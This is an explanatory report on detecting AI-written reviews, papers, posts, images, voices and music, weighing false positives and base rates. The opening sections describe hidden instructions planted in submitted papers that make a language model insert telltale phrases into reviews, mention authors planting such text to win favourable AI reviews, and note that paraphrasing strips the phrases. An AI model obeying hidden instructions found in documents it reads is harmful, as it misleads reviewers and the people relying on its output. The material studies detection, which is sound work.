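The candidates have to be rare in human reviews. Rao and colleagues also tried a set of 1,000 technical terms, but human reviews contained an average of about 4.6 of them. A randomly drawn term appeared in 0.4% of the reviews, while a randomly drawn citation appeared in none.

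A conference checks thousands of reviews, so it also needs to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag. That can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual reviews:

family-wise error rate ≤ (candidate phrases found in all the reviews) / W

As a negative control, Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, another machine-learning conference, for the invented citations. They found 0.032 per review, or about 320. Dividing 320 by 109,989 gives about a 0.3% chance that the organisers would have falsely flagged anyone if they had planted citations in those papers.

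With the Bonferroni correction, the textbook method, the organisers could never have flagged a review. It divides the tolerated error equally among the reviews, so a 5% limit would allow each of the 10,022 reviews an error rate of about 1 in 200,000. A citation chosen from 109,989 possibilities can't meet that standard. Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how often the candidate citations occur in the reviews, since most human reviews contain none. If the count is too high, they discard some citations or reviews before looking up which citation belongs to which paper. When they added 100 AI reviews with planted citations, the test caught all 100 at a 1% limit and 92 at a 0.1% limit, with no false flags.

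Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate for ICML's pairs of phrases at 0.0001. The conference checked at least 795 reviews, so the average false-positive rate per review was at most about 1 in 8 million. Even if only 1 in 1,000 reviews had involved a language model and the check had caught a tenth of those, over 99.8% of the matches would have been correct. Drawing new phrases for each paper also avoids the risk of a bad watermark key, since an unlucky choice affects only one paper's reviews.

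This calculation covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer who discovered the instruction and complained about it might quote both phrases, so someone at ICML read every flagged review. A match also doesn't show how much of the review came from a model. This would have been a serious limitation under Policy B, but ICML took no action against reviewers under that policy, and any use broke the rule under Policy A.

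The check certainly missed some violations, so the 795 reviews are a minimum. Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in ICML's trials, but reviewers knew about the trick for almost the whole reviewing period and could remove the phrases. Rewording can also remove them. When a second model paraphrased the reviews in the 2025 experiments, at least 94% of the invented citations survived, but none of the planted opening sentences did.

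### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading confidential submissions to chatbots. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. ICML's reviewers had at least agreed to the ban, though not necessarily to the use of hidden instructions to enforce it.

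Auer writes that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instruction, as some authors have done to get favourable AI reviews. He changed his mind when he found a hidden instruction in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells any reviewer who reports the text not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who doesn't report it could still mark down an innocent author, and ICML's figure of 0.0001 doesn't include such errors.

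Another NeurIPS reviewer, Sara Atito, saw the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If the telltale phrases were also the same, the guarantee from random assignment wouldn't apply. The Transmitter quotes one of the phrases, "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. A reviewer who often used it could match on every paper. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective, so outsiders can't work out its false-positive rate.

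Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led the effort at ICML, says researchers there showed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

### NeurIPS judges papers with Pangram

Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for them required authors to write the final text substantially themselves and to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". The organisers ran Pangram on 969 submissions, and 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100%. After switching to windows of about 100 words, which lowered the scores, NeurIPS applied this rule:

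| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors said they hadn't used AI, or said nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The figures are slightly puzzling, because NeurIPS also reports that 12.7% of submissions, about 123, scored at least 90% with these windows. Some of the papers in the table's second row presumably also scored that high.

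The extra conditions work well only if Pangram is right. A lower threshold seems fair for authors who lie about not using AI, but an author who truthfully denied it could have a paper rejected at 50%, while one who admitted some AI use would not be rejected until 80%. Counting another rejection against an author has a similar flaw, since the author's style may have triggered both flags.

Critics say nobody calibrated Pangram on the kind of papers it screened. The organisers' main answer is a negative control of 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. None scored even 50%. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could be as high as about 1.9%, which would mean at most 18 false flags among the 969 submissions. Even if all 18 were among the 178 rejected papers, 90% of the rejected papers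 would have contained AI text. NeurIPS cites audits of Pangram that put the rate under 0.1%, which would mean about one false flag.

The result is reassuring mainly because so many submissions scored highly. With the default windows, 70.5% of them scored at least 50%, and a false-positive rate of 1.9% can explain very few of those scores. At FAccT's 2025 meeting, only 2 of 204 papers scored that high. The same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about four papers there, so both could be mistakes.

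The control is imperfect because its published scores come from the default windows, while the rejections were based on shorter ones, which give the detector less text to judge. This probably matters little, since a human-written paper would score 80% only if the detector misjudged most of its windows, and that would happen only if something in the author's style kept misleading it.

The more serious weakness is that the track allowed AI copy-editing, and papers from 2022 contain none. To test whether Pangram would flag such editing, the organisers took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 make changes ranging from proofreading to wholesale rewriting. Pangram flagged the forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones. It also never flagged a passage when AI had written only the last 20% or less. But with ten passages, the true false-positive rate for any one kind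 of edit could be as high as 26%, and an earlier version of Pangram had flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts in another test.

The critics are mostly wrong about authors who wrote without AI, but right about authors who had AI copy-edit every paragraph. NeurIPS could have tested this by having AI copy-edit all 159 control papers and then applying its actual rejection rule to them.

### Appeals and the cost of a rejection

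For the 123 borderline papers, authors had until 15 June to prove that they had followed the policy. NeurIPS asked for an online version history with one checkpoint from before the AI edits and another from after them, plus an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. This request suits authors who used AI and kept careful records. An author who used no AI has no such checkpoints, although NeurIPS said it might accept equivalent evidence. The policy, as reproduced in the NeurIPS announcement, hadn't asked authors to keep drafts.

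NeurIPS normally allowed no appeal of the 178 rejections. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the other 123 cases. A count of failed appeals wouldn't measure Pangram's errors anyway, because an honest author might have lost the drafts.

The organisers defend putting the burden of proof on authors by arguing that a reader can't tell responsible AI use from careless use, and that reviewers shouldn't have to do the work of finding out. England's student ombudsman, by contrast, expects universities to prove misconduct themselves. A conference has more freedom to shift the burden to authors, since nobody is entitled to have a paper accepted and authors can submit it elsewhere.

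A wrongful rejection is still harmful. Fortune (2026) notes that hiring and tenure in academic AI often depend on publications, and a rejection also affects co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. At ICML, one person's review could lead to the rejection of a paper that several people had written. If a wrongful rejection is 50 times as bad as a miss, a flag must be at least 98% likely to be right. ICML's matches easily meet that standard. NeurIPS's rejections would meet it at the audited error rate, but the FAccT control alone guarantees only about 90%, and neither figure accounts for permitted editing.

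Consent to a clear ban removes some of the doubt about correct flags, because a person who agreed to it can't plausibly say that the AI use was allowed. ICML's total ban left almost no room for that argument, much less than the wording "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes" did. Consent doesn't reduce the harm to a reviewer or author whom a conference wrongly flags.

### Using a score only to decide what to read

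ICLR took less risk with its 2026 conference. In late 2025, amid complaints about AI reviews described in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the conference said it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. ICLR used detectors to flag suspicious papers and reviews for its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. Because detectors make mistakes, it acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

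Pangram estimated that 9% of ICLR's submissions were more than half AI text. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 900 of them written by AI, and uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would flag 810 AI papers and 91 human ones for an extra reading by the chairs. That reading harms the human authors only if a chair finds a real fault or lets the score influence her judgment. Relying on the chairs' reading also means more AI papers are missed, since a chair may find nothing concrete in one that was carefully checked.

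Ordinary reviewing doesn't reliably catch invented references, even though anyone can look a reference up. Fortune reports that NeurIPS accepted papers with fabricated citations in 2025, when its main track took only about a quarter of submissions. A detector might have helped by showing reviewers where to look.

Editors can also question authors about their papers. In August 2026 Shah tried this at the journal TMLR with ten papers that were already heading for rejection without review. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), one author withdrew, one was too busy to talk and one missed the appointment. Shah met the other seven and asked, for example, what their symbols meant and where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Three of them couldn't answer even the basic questions, and the journal rejected all ten papers.

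This is a useful check because an author who can't explain a paper shouldn't be publishing it, however it was written. But Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the trial doesn't show how often people who wrote sound papers would struggle to explain them, especially if they were nervous or speaking a second language.

### Magazines and book publishers

Magazine editors face the same rise in submissions with fewer staff. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that his workload has grown by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some detectors could help editors who check the results. He also advises editors to reject suspected AI submissions without accusing anyone.

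His distinction greatly affects how much harm an error does. If a magazine buys 1 story in 100, a silent rejection based on a false flag usually does the writer no harm, because the editor would have turned the story down anyway. An accusation harms the writer whether or not the story was any good. But a writer who is silently rejected never learns about the flag and can't contest it, so the editor may go on making the same mistake.

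A writer with a contract or a client has more to lose from a false positive. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a publishing deal over one. Some publishing software now has detection built in. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) mentions PubShield, a Pangram partner that scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism.

The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client had emailed her to say several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which McGraw says she wrote entirely herself. The client hired someone else and told NPR that she had based the choice on experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Outsiders can't check either account, which is typical of these cases. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will look human.

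### Is a public label a mild consequence?

Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers scan posts published since 21 July 2026 with Pangram. As McPhee (2026) explains in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, the reader picks "scan for AI text" from a menu and sees the percentage of AI content. Substack doesn't label posts automatically. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, objects to what he calls "Claudefishing", in which readers give time and attention to AI text without knowing it.

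Under Substack's stated policies, a scan has only slight consequences. Substack told 404 Media that scans don't affect how readers discover posts, and that writers can report mistaken scans and have them removed (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*). Writers can also scan a draft privately, turn scanning off for any post, and add a "How I make this" statement about their use of AI. One writer quoted by Substack used the statement to explain that English isn't their first language and that AI shapes the prose but not the substance.

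But the writer doesn't control what readers do with the number. Tech Trenches points out that a reader starts the scan, but the result attaches to the writer. Opting out can also look suspicious, because readers then see "AI detection unavailable". Hybrid Horizons argues that the percentage looks like a measurement and the writer's statement looks like a defence. A university hearing can at least clear a student before any penalty, but a Substack reader can take a screenshot of a false flag before the writer knows about it, and the screenshot remains even if the scan is removed.

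Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, estimates its false-positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a writer with 100 posts would have about a 1% chance of ever getting a false flag, if each post is scanned once and the errors are independent. But readers can also scan excerpts. In July 2026, someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI and pointed to a section of about 300 words in an old post. DeBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram rated the section 100% AI with high confidence. He then submitted the whole post, about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence.

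DeBoer says he never uses AI to write or edit. Whether or not that is true, the two verdicts conflict, so at least one is wrong. An essay of that length contains about 16 such sections. If Pangram had a 0.5% false-positive rate on short excerpts and its errors were independent, a reader who tested every section would have a nearly 8% chance of finding at least one section wrongly flagged as AI. A hostile reader would also start with the section that sounds most like a chatbot.

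Labelling text as AI-generated is even riskier where AI text is rare. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports an analysis by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers. Pangram labelled 10 of them as at least 80% AI. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, all 10 flags are probably right. At 1%, about three would be wrong, each on a column by someone with a public reputation.

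Leaving articles unlabeled also has a downside, because few writers disclose AI use voluntarily. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) checked 100 articles that a detector had flagged and found that only five disclosed any AI use. It also found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims, which gives readers good reason to want to know how an article was written.

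The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, chose a more cautious design in July 2026. It had asked authors to disclose AI use, but some disclosed trivial help and others played down heavy use. It now labels posts automatically based on their Pangram scores, using broad bands such as "Partly AI-written" and "Mostly AI-written". EA Forum (2026) set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can preview the label on a draft or dispute it with a moderator. The moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate", but they don't explain how they established who wrote the posts.

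Broad bands avoid the false precision of a percentage, and a boundary that tolerates some misses protects people who used AI only to correct their grammar. The preview lets honest writers object before anyone else sees the label, although it also helps others evade it. With these protections, a label can do fairly little harm on a forum that accepts AI-assisted writing. The same label could harm a ghostwriter, or a novelist whose readers are paying for her own prose, as much as a formal finding of misconduct would.

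## Detecting AI-made images, voices, video and music

Mistaking a human-written blog post for AI output mainly hurts its author, but the same mistake about a real photograph or recording can also lock a customer out of her bank account or discredit evidence of a war crime. Image detectors also make far more errors on pictures from social media than the best text detectors make on essays.

### What media detectors look for

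Many image generators build a picture in compressed form and then expand it to full size, which leaves faint regular patterns in the pixels. Some detectors learn to recognise these patterns. Video detectors can also measure how frames change over time, and voice detectors check the frequencies of speech for oddities. General-purpose AI models that accept images can use other clues, such as a scene that makes no sense, a caption or a visible watermark.

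*Reality Perception Gap* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 10,000 videos, explains that repeated compression by social media platforms strips out the fine patterns, so detectors miss more fakes. Imperfect cameras also distort real footage in ways that resemble these patterns, which causes false positives. As a result, every method tested in *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of the traces left by the expanding step, raises false alarms on degraded real photographs.

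Laboratory test scores can also depend on file properties rather than signs of AI generation. In GenImage, a benchmark of millions of images, differences in compression and resolution distorted the results, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a competition entry that labelled any recording fake if its sampling rate wasn't 16 kHz. The entry made no errors on the real recordings the organisers had published, but it flagged 11.25% of the real recordings they had held back as fake. Its makers suspect the sampling-rate rule caused these errors, but they couldn't check.

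*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) points out that voice tests often include only one kind of real speech, such as clean reading. A detector with a low false-positive rate on audiobook narration may have a higher one on bank customers calling from a noisy street.

### Two field tests of image detectors

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers checked each AI image against evidence such as the creator's own disclosure or the original photograph. The researchers then tested 24 detectors, including these:

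| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 |
| Kimi K3 (general-purpose) | 57.3% | 3.1% | 18 |
| PE-518 (image detector) | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 |
| B-Free (image detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 |
| FakeVLM (forensic language model) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 |
| PGC (image detector) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 |

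No detector caught more than about two-thirds of the AI images, and a flag from PGC was almost no evidence that an image was AI-made. PE-518 averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 60.6% on these images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivity and the share of genuine images that pass, so guessing scores 50%.

Small edits were especially hard to catch. In one case, someone erased two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. In the same test on 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both versions in 17.

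When Yu and colleagues cropped the surrounding post out of 126 images, the average sensitivity of the image detectors rose by 5 percentage points, while that of the general-purpose models fell by 13. GPT-5.6's sensitivity dropped from 62% to 34%. The general-purpose models had been using captions and visible watermarks, which anyone reposting a fake can remove.

These sensitivities may not hold for other fakes. The collection includes only images that someone had already exposed or disclosed as AI-made, and the general-purpose models may have seen some of them in training. The detectors also tend to miss the same images. Of the AI images, 37% were missed by at least three-quarters of the detectors, so several detectors failing to flag an image is much weaker evidence that it is real than it seems.

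The other test is larger but has less reliable labels. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from posts on X that users had marked as misleading. Half were AI-generated, and half were real pictures with false captions. The detectors had sensitivities of 41% to 70% and false-positive rates of 15% to 31%.

B-Free flagged 3.1% of the genuine photographs in the first test and 27.8% in the second. AI software assigned most of the second test's labels, and people who checked a sample disagreed with 8% of those for real images, so wrong labels could explain only part of the gap. Differences between the pictures probably explain more, because the first test used credited photographs and the second used images that people had reposted on X. A fact-checker who receives a picture from social media should therefore expect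 a false-positive rate closer to the second figure.

Chrysidis and colleagues also measured how quickly detectors go out of date. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the sensitivity of the detector RINE fell from 75% to 39%, while false-positive rates stayed roughly stable. At RINE's overall false-positive rate of 30.5%, this drop in sensitivity cuts the likelihood ratio of a flag from 2.4 to 1.3. The usual explanation, given by the computer scientist Siwei Lyu in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), is that detectors fail on new kinds of AI image that weren't in their training data.

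Tests of commercial detectors have been small. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial services typically did better than open-source detectors, but it included only 21 real images. A detector that flagged none of the 21 could still have a false-positive rate of 13%.

### Cloned voices at a call centre

Voice detectors seem to work well on clean audio. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that they performed better than image detectors, and that the best ones recognised cloned voices even in heavily altered audio. But a telephone line removes much of the sound these detectors rely on.

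In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reproduce real calls. They had 80 people phone call-centre agents, posing as either honest customers or fraudsters with cloned voices. The fraudsters either fed the fake voice directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine speech, the leading system caught 88.2% of the directly fed fakes and 76.3% of those played aloud. That threshold depends on only about 11 of 1,143 genuine segments, so the false-positive rate on real customers could differ noticeably from 1%.

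Suppose a bank takes a million calls, of which 1 in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and its detector has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fake calls and 9,999 genuine ones, so only about 1 in 106 flagged calls is fake. With the lower sensitivity that Delgado and colleagues measured for loudspeaker fakes, the figure would be 1 in 132. The rarity of fraud reduces the share of correct flags far more than the lower sensitivity does.

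Blocking every flagged caller would shut out about 10,000 customers to stop 95 frauds. The bank could instead hang up and dial the number on file. Suppose 98% of fraudsters fail this check because the real customer denies making the call or nobody answers. Suppose 5% of genuine customers also fail, mostly because they miss the call.

| Stage | Fake calls | Genuine calls | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
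| All calls | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged and failed the call-back | 93 | 500 | 16% |

The call-back clears 95% of the wrongly flagged customers and misses only two of the frauds the detector caught. If each call takes three minutes, the bank spends about five and a half hours of staff time per fraud stopped, which is worthwhile if a typical fraud costs thousands of pounds. The remaining 500 genuine customers need another way to prove who they are, because a caller who fails both checks is still probably honest.

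The bank can also run the detector only on calls that are more likely to be fake. Suppose 1% of all calls ask for a large payment to a new recipient, but 90% of calls with cloned voices do. Nearly 1% of those 10,000 payment calls would be fake, and about 46% of the detector's flags would be right. The bank would need to make only about 185 call-backs, but it would no longer check the other ten fake calls.

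Public tests of voice detectors are only starting to cover phone calls. Podonos, which runs a voice-detection benchmark, has released versions of its 4,524 clips that simulate landline, mobile and internet calls. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by a company that sells a detector, nobody had published results on those versions.

### Remote identity checks

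When someone opens a bank account online, the bank may ask for a live video of her face and check it for signs of a deepfake. The base rate can change overnight, because attackers choose when to try. At 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, 9% of flagged videos are fake when 1 attempt in 1,000 is fake, and 91% are fake when a criminal group raises that rate to 1 in 10. An honest customer has a 1% chance of being rejected in both cases.

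Attackers can also try again. If each fake has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 14 attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries may not help an honest customer with an old phone, because her camera could trigger the detector every time. A bank should therefore limit suspicious retries but give rejected customers another option, such as visiting a branch.

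ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes shown to the sensor, has testers calculate the miss rate for each type of attack and, separately, the rejection rate for honest users. Miss rates for each attack type are more useful than a single average because a criminal who finds one method that works will keep using it. Average sensitivity across ten attack types could be 95% even if half the attempts of one type got through.

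A certificate also needs to cover the route an attacker would use. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers video fed directly into the software, bypassing the camera. A high score on clean images also does not guarantee a high score on altered ones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

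### Music: uploads or streams?

AI content is extremely common among new files on music streaming services, the opposite of the situation in call centres. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated to collect royalties for music that nobody listens to.

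The base rate therefore depends on what one counts. Deezer's description of its detector names the generators it recognises, including Suno and Udio, but gives no error rates. The table assumes 95% sensitivity, two possible false-positive rates, and that errors are equally likely on popular and obscure songs:

| What is counted | Share that is AI | Flags that are right, 1% false-positive rate | Flags that are right, 0.1% false-positive rate |
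|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads on a peak day | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| All streams | 2% | 66% | 95% |
| Streams by real listeners | 0.3% | 22% | 74% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of the uploads Deezer flagged would be AI-generated. But Deezer would also wrongly flag about 900 human-made tracks on each peak day, and human-made music would account for over three-quarters of the genuine listening to flagged tracks.

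When Deezer flags a track, it labels it and leaves it out of editorial playlists and automatic recommendations, but listeners can still find and play it. This fairly mild response suits a high volume of unwanted uploads, and a label is easy to reverse. A mistaken flag can still harm a new musician, who may depend on recommendations to find any listeners. The harm will grow when Deezer introduces a switch, due by the end of 2026, that removes flagged artists from a user's search results.

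Deleting a track requires stronger evidence than a flag. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would remove tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Fraudulent streaming is evidence of abuse separate from the flag, and removing a song that nobody plays does little harm even if a person made it.

Error rates also matter for Deezer's claims about its listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people do have some. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human songs, a collection of 500 human songs would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.01%, the chance would be 5%. The 57% figure is therefore convincing only if the false-positive rate is very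 low. Results from the free tool Deezer launched in June for checking playlists on other services need a very low rate too (Dent, 2026, *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*).

### Labels on genuine photographs

A platform's label on a photograph can be wrong because the detector made a mistake or because the label exaggerates a small edit. Suppose a platform scans a million photographs a day, 5% of them AI-generated, with a detector as accurate as Gemini in the first field test. It would correctly label 30,000 photographs as AI-generated and wrongly label about 15,000, so a third of its labels would be false.

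Detectors can also flag real photographs that have only been edited with AI. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a study for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) used AI to improve the lighting and blur the background of 15 news photographs. Detection tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the edited photographs as AI-generated, depending on the tool. The co-founder of one of the tools, ScamAI, said that it treats any photograph with an AI filter as manipulated. That definition may suit a forensic laboratory, but a reader who sees "AI-generated" will think the event never happened.

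In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Photographers face similar risks outside the big platforms. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* points out that they rarely get to choose which detector a contest judge or forum moderator trusts.

### When people call genuine footage fake

During the war between Israel, the United States and Iran in March 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Many people pointed to a speech in which he seemed to have six fingers. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the sixth finger was an effect of the light in low-quality copies, but that one post treating it as a sign of AI got nearly five million views.

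Netanyahu responded with a video filmed in a café on 15 March, holding up his five fingers. The next day Iran's Tasnim News Agency called this video fake too, citing a screenshot of a detector result as evidence. X's chatbot, Grok, also labelled it a deepfake in some answers. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that experts confirmed the video was authentic, and that the café had posted its own photographs and videos of the visit.

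One detector, Hive, had rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, viewers also mistook ordinary compression faults, such as coffee that didn't seem to move in the cup, for signs of AI.

In the NewsGuard audit, the same Hive tool flagged none of the 15 unedited war photographs. By the same reasoning as before, its false-positive rate on such pictures could be as high as 18%. Two other tools flagged 20% and 40% of the photographs, and the average across all five tools was 13%. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can try every tool and publish only a result that labels it AI-generated. If the tools' errors were independent, at least one of the five would flag a genuine photograph 55% of the time.

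A politician caught on a real recording can also benefit from these doubts, an advantage the legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the probability that a recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. Suppose the detector has 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. If voters think 10% of damaging recordings are fake, a recording that passes still has a 4% chance of being fake. If they think half are fake, the chance is 29%. A denial can therefore become more believable because voters think fakes are common, even if the number of fakes hasn't changed.

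People may have become more suspicious of real recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people play an online game in which they judged whether voices were real. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which means the false-positive rate rose from 27% to 36%.

The comparison is imperfect because many of the recordings were different and the players chose to take part. About half the clips were fake, so players had reason to be suspicious. People may be slower to dismiss a recording in the news as fake.

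A case from Sudan suggests that denials don't always work. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies on X and found that 91% expressed distrust of his statement and 2% expressed belief in it. Some people pointed out that the recording had inside jokes and overlapping voices, which they thought AI couldn't yet imitate. Others didn't trust Ardol. His unpopularity may have mattered as much as anything in the recording, so a better-liked politician might have been more successful. Popular replies also don't represent public opinion.

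### Detector results in court

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes how the International Criminal Court, where phone videos and social media posts are now ordinary evidence, should handle claims that a video might be AI-generated. Under this procedure, the party offering a video first shows where it came from and how investigators preserved it. An opponent who wants closer scrutiny must then give a specific reason to doubt that video, and the judges decide how much further checking is proportionate.

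The court's statute forbids making an accused person prove that evidence is fake. Dashti argues that the second step does not do this, because the accused needs to give only a concrete reason for a closer look, and the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The threshold must stay low because defence teams may lack the original files and the money for experts. But without any threshold, a lawyer could force an expensive examination of every video just by mentioning deepfakes.

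Dashti would let either side use a detector's result, but only as context. The statistics support that caution. A detector with a 1.6% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about three images in a case file of 200 genuine ones. If its errors were independent, it would have a 96% chance of flagging at least one. A defence lawyer who scanned the whole file could therefore almost always find an image to object to. The court should ask how many items the lawyer scanned and whether anything besides the flag casts doubt on the image.

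Prosecutors can't rely on a clean detector result to prove that a file is authentic, because detectors pass many edited photographs. An unbroken record of custody shows only that nobody changed the file after investigators obtained it. Provenance metadata can help, but Dashti argues that its absence shouldn't count against a witness who filmed an attack on an ordinary phone. Stronger evidence comes from outside the file, such as satellite images of the same damage, weather records from that day, or another person's video of the same event.
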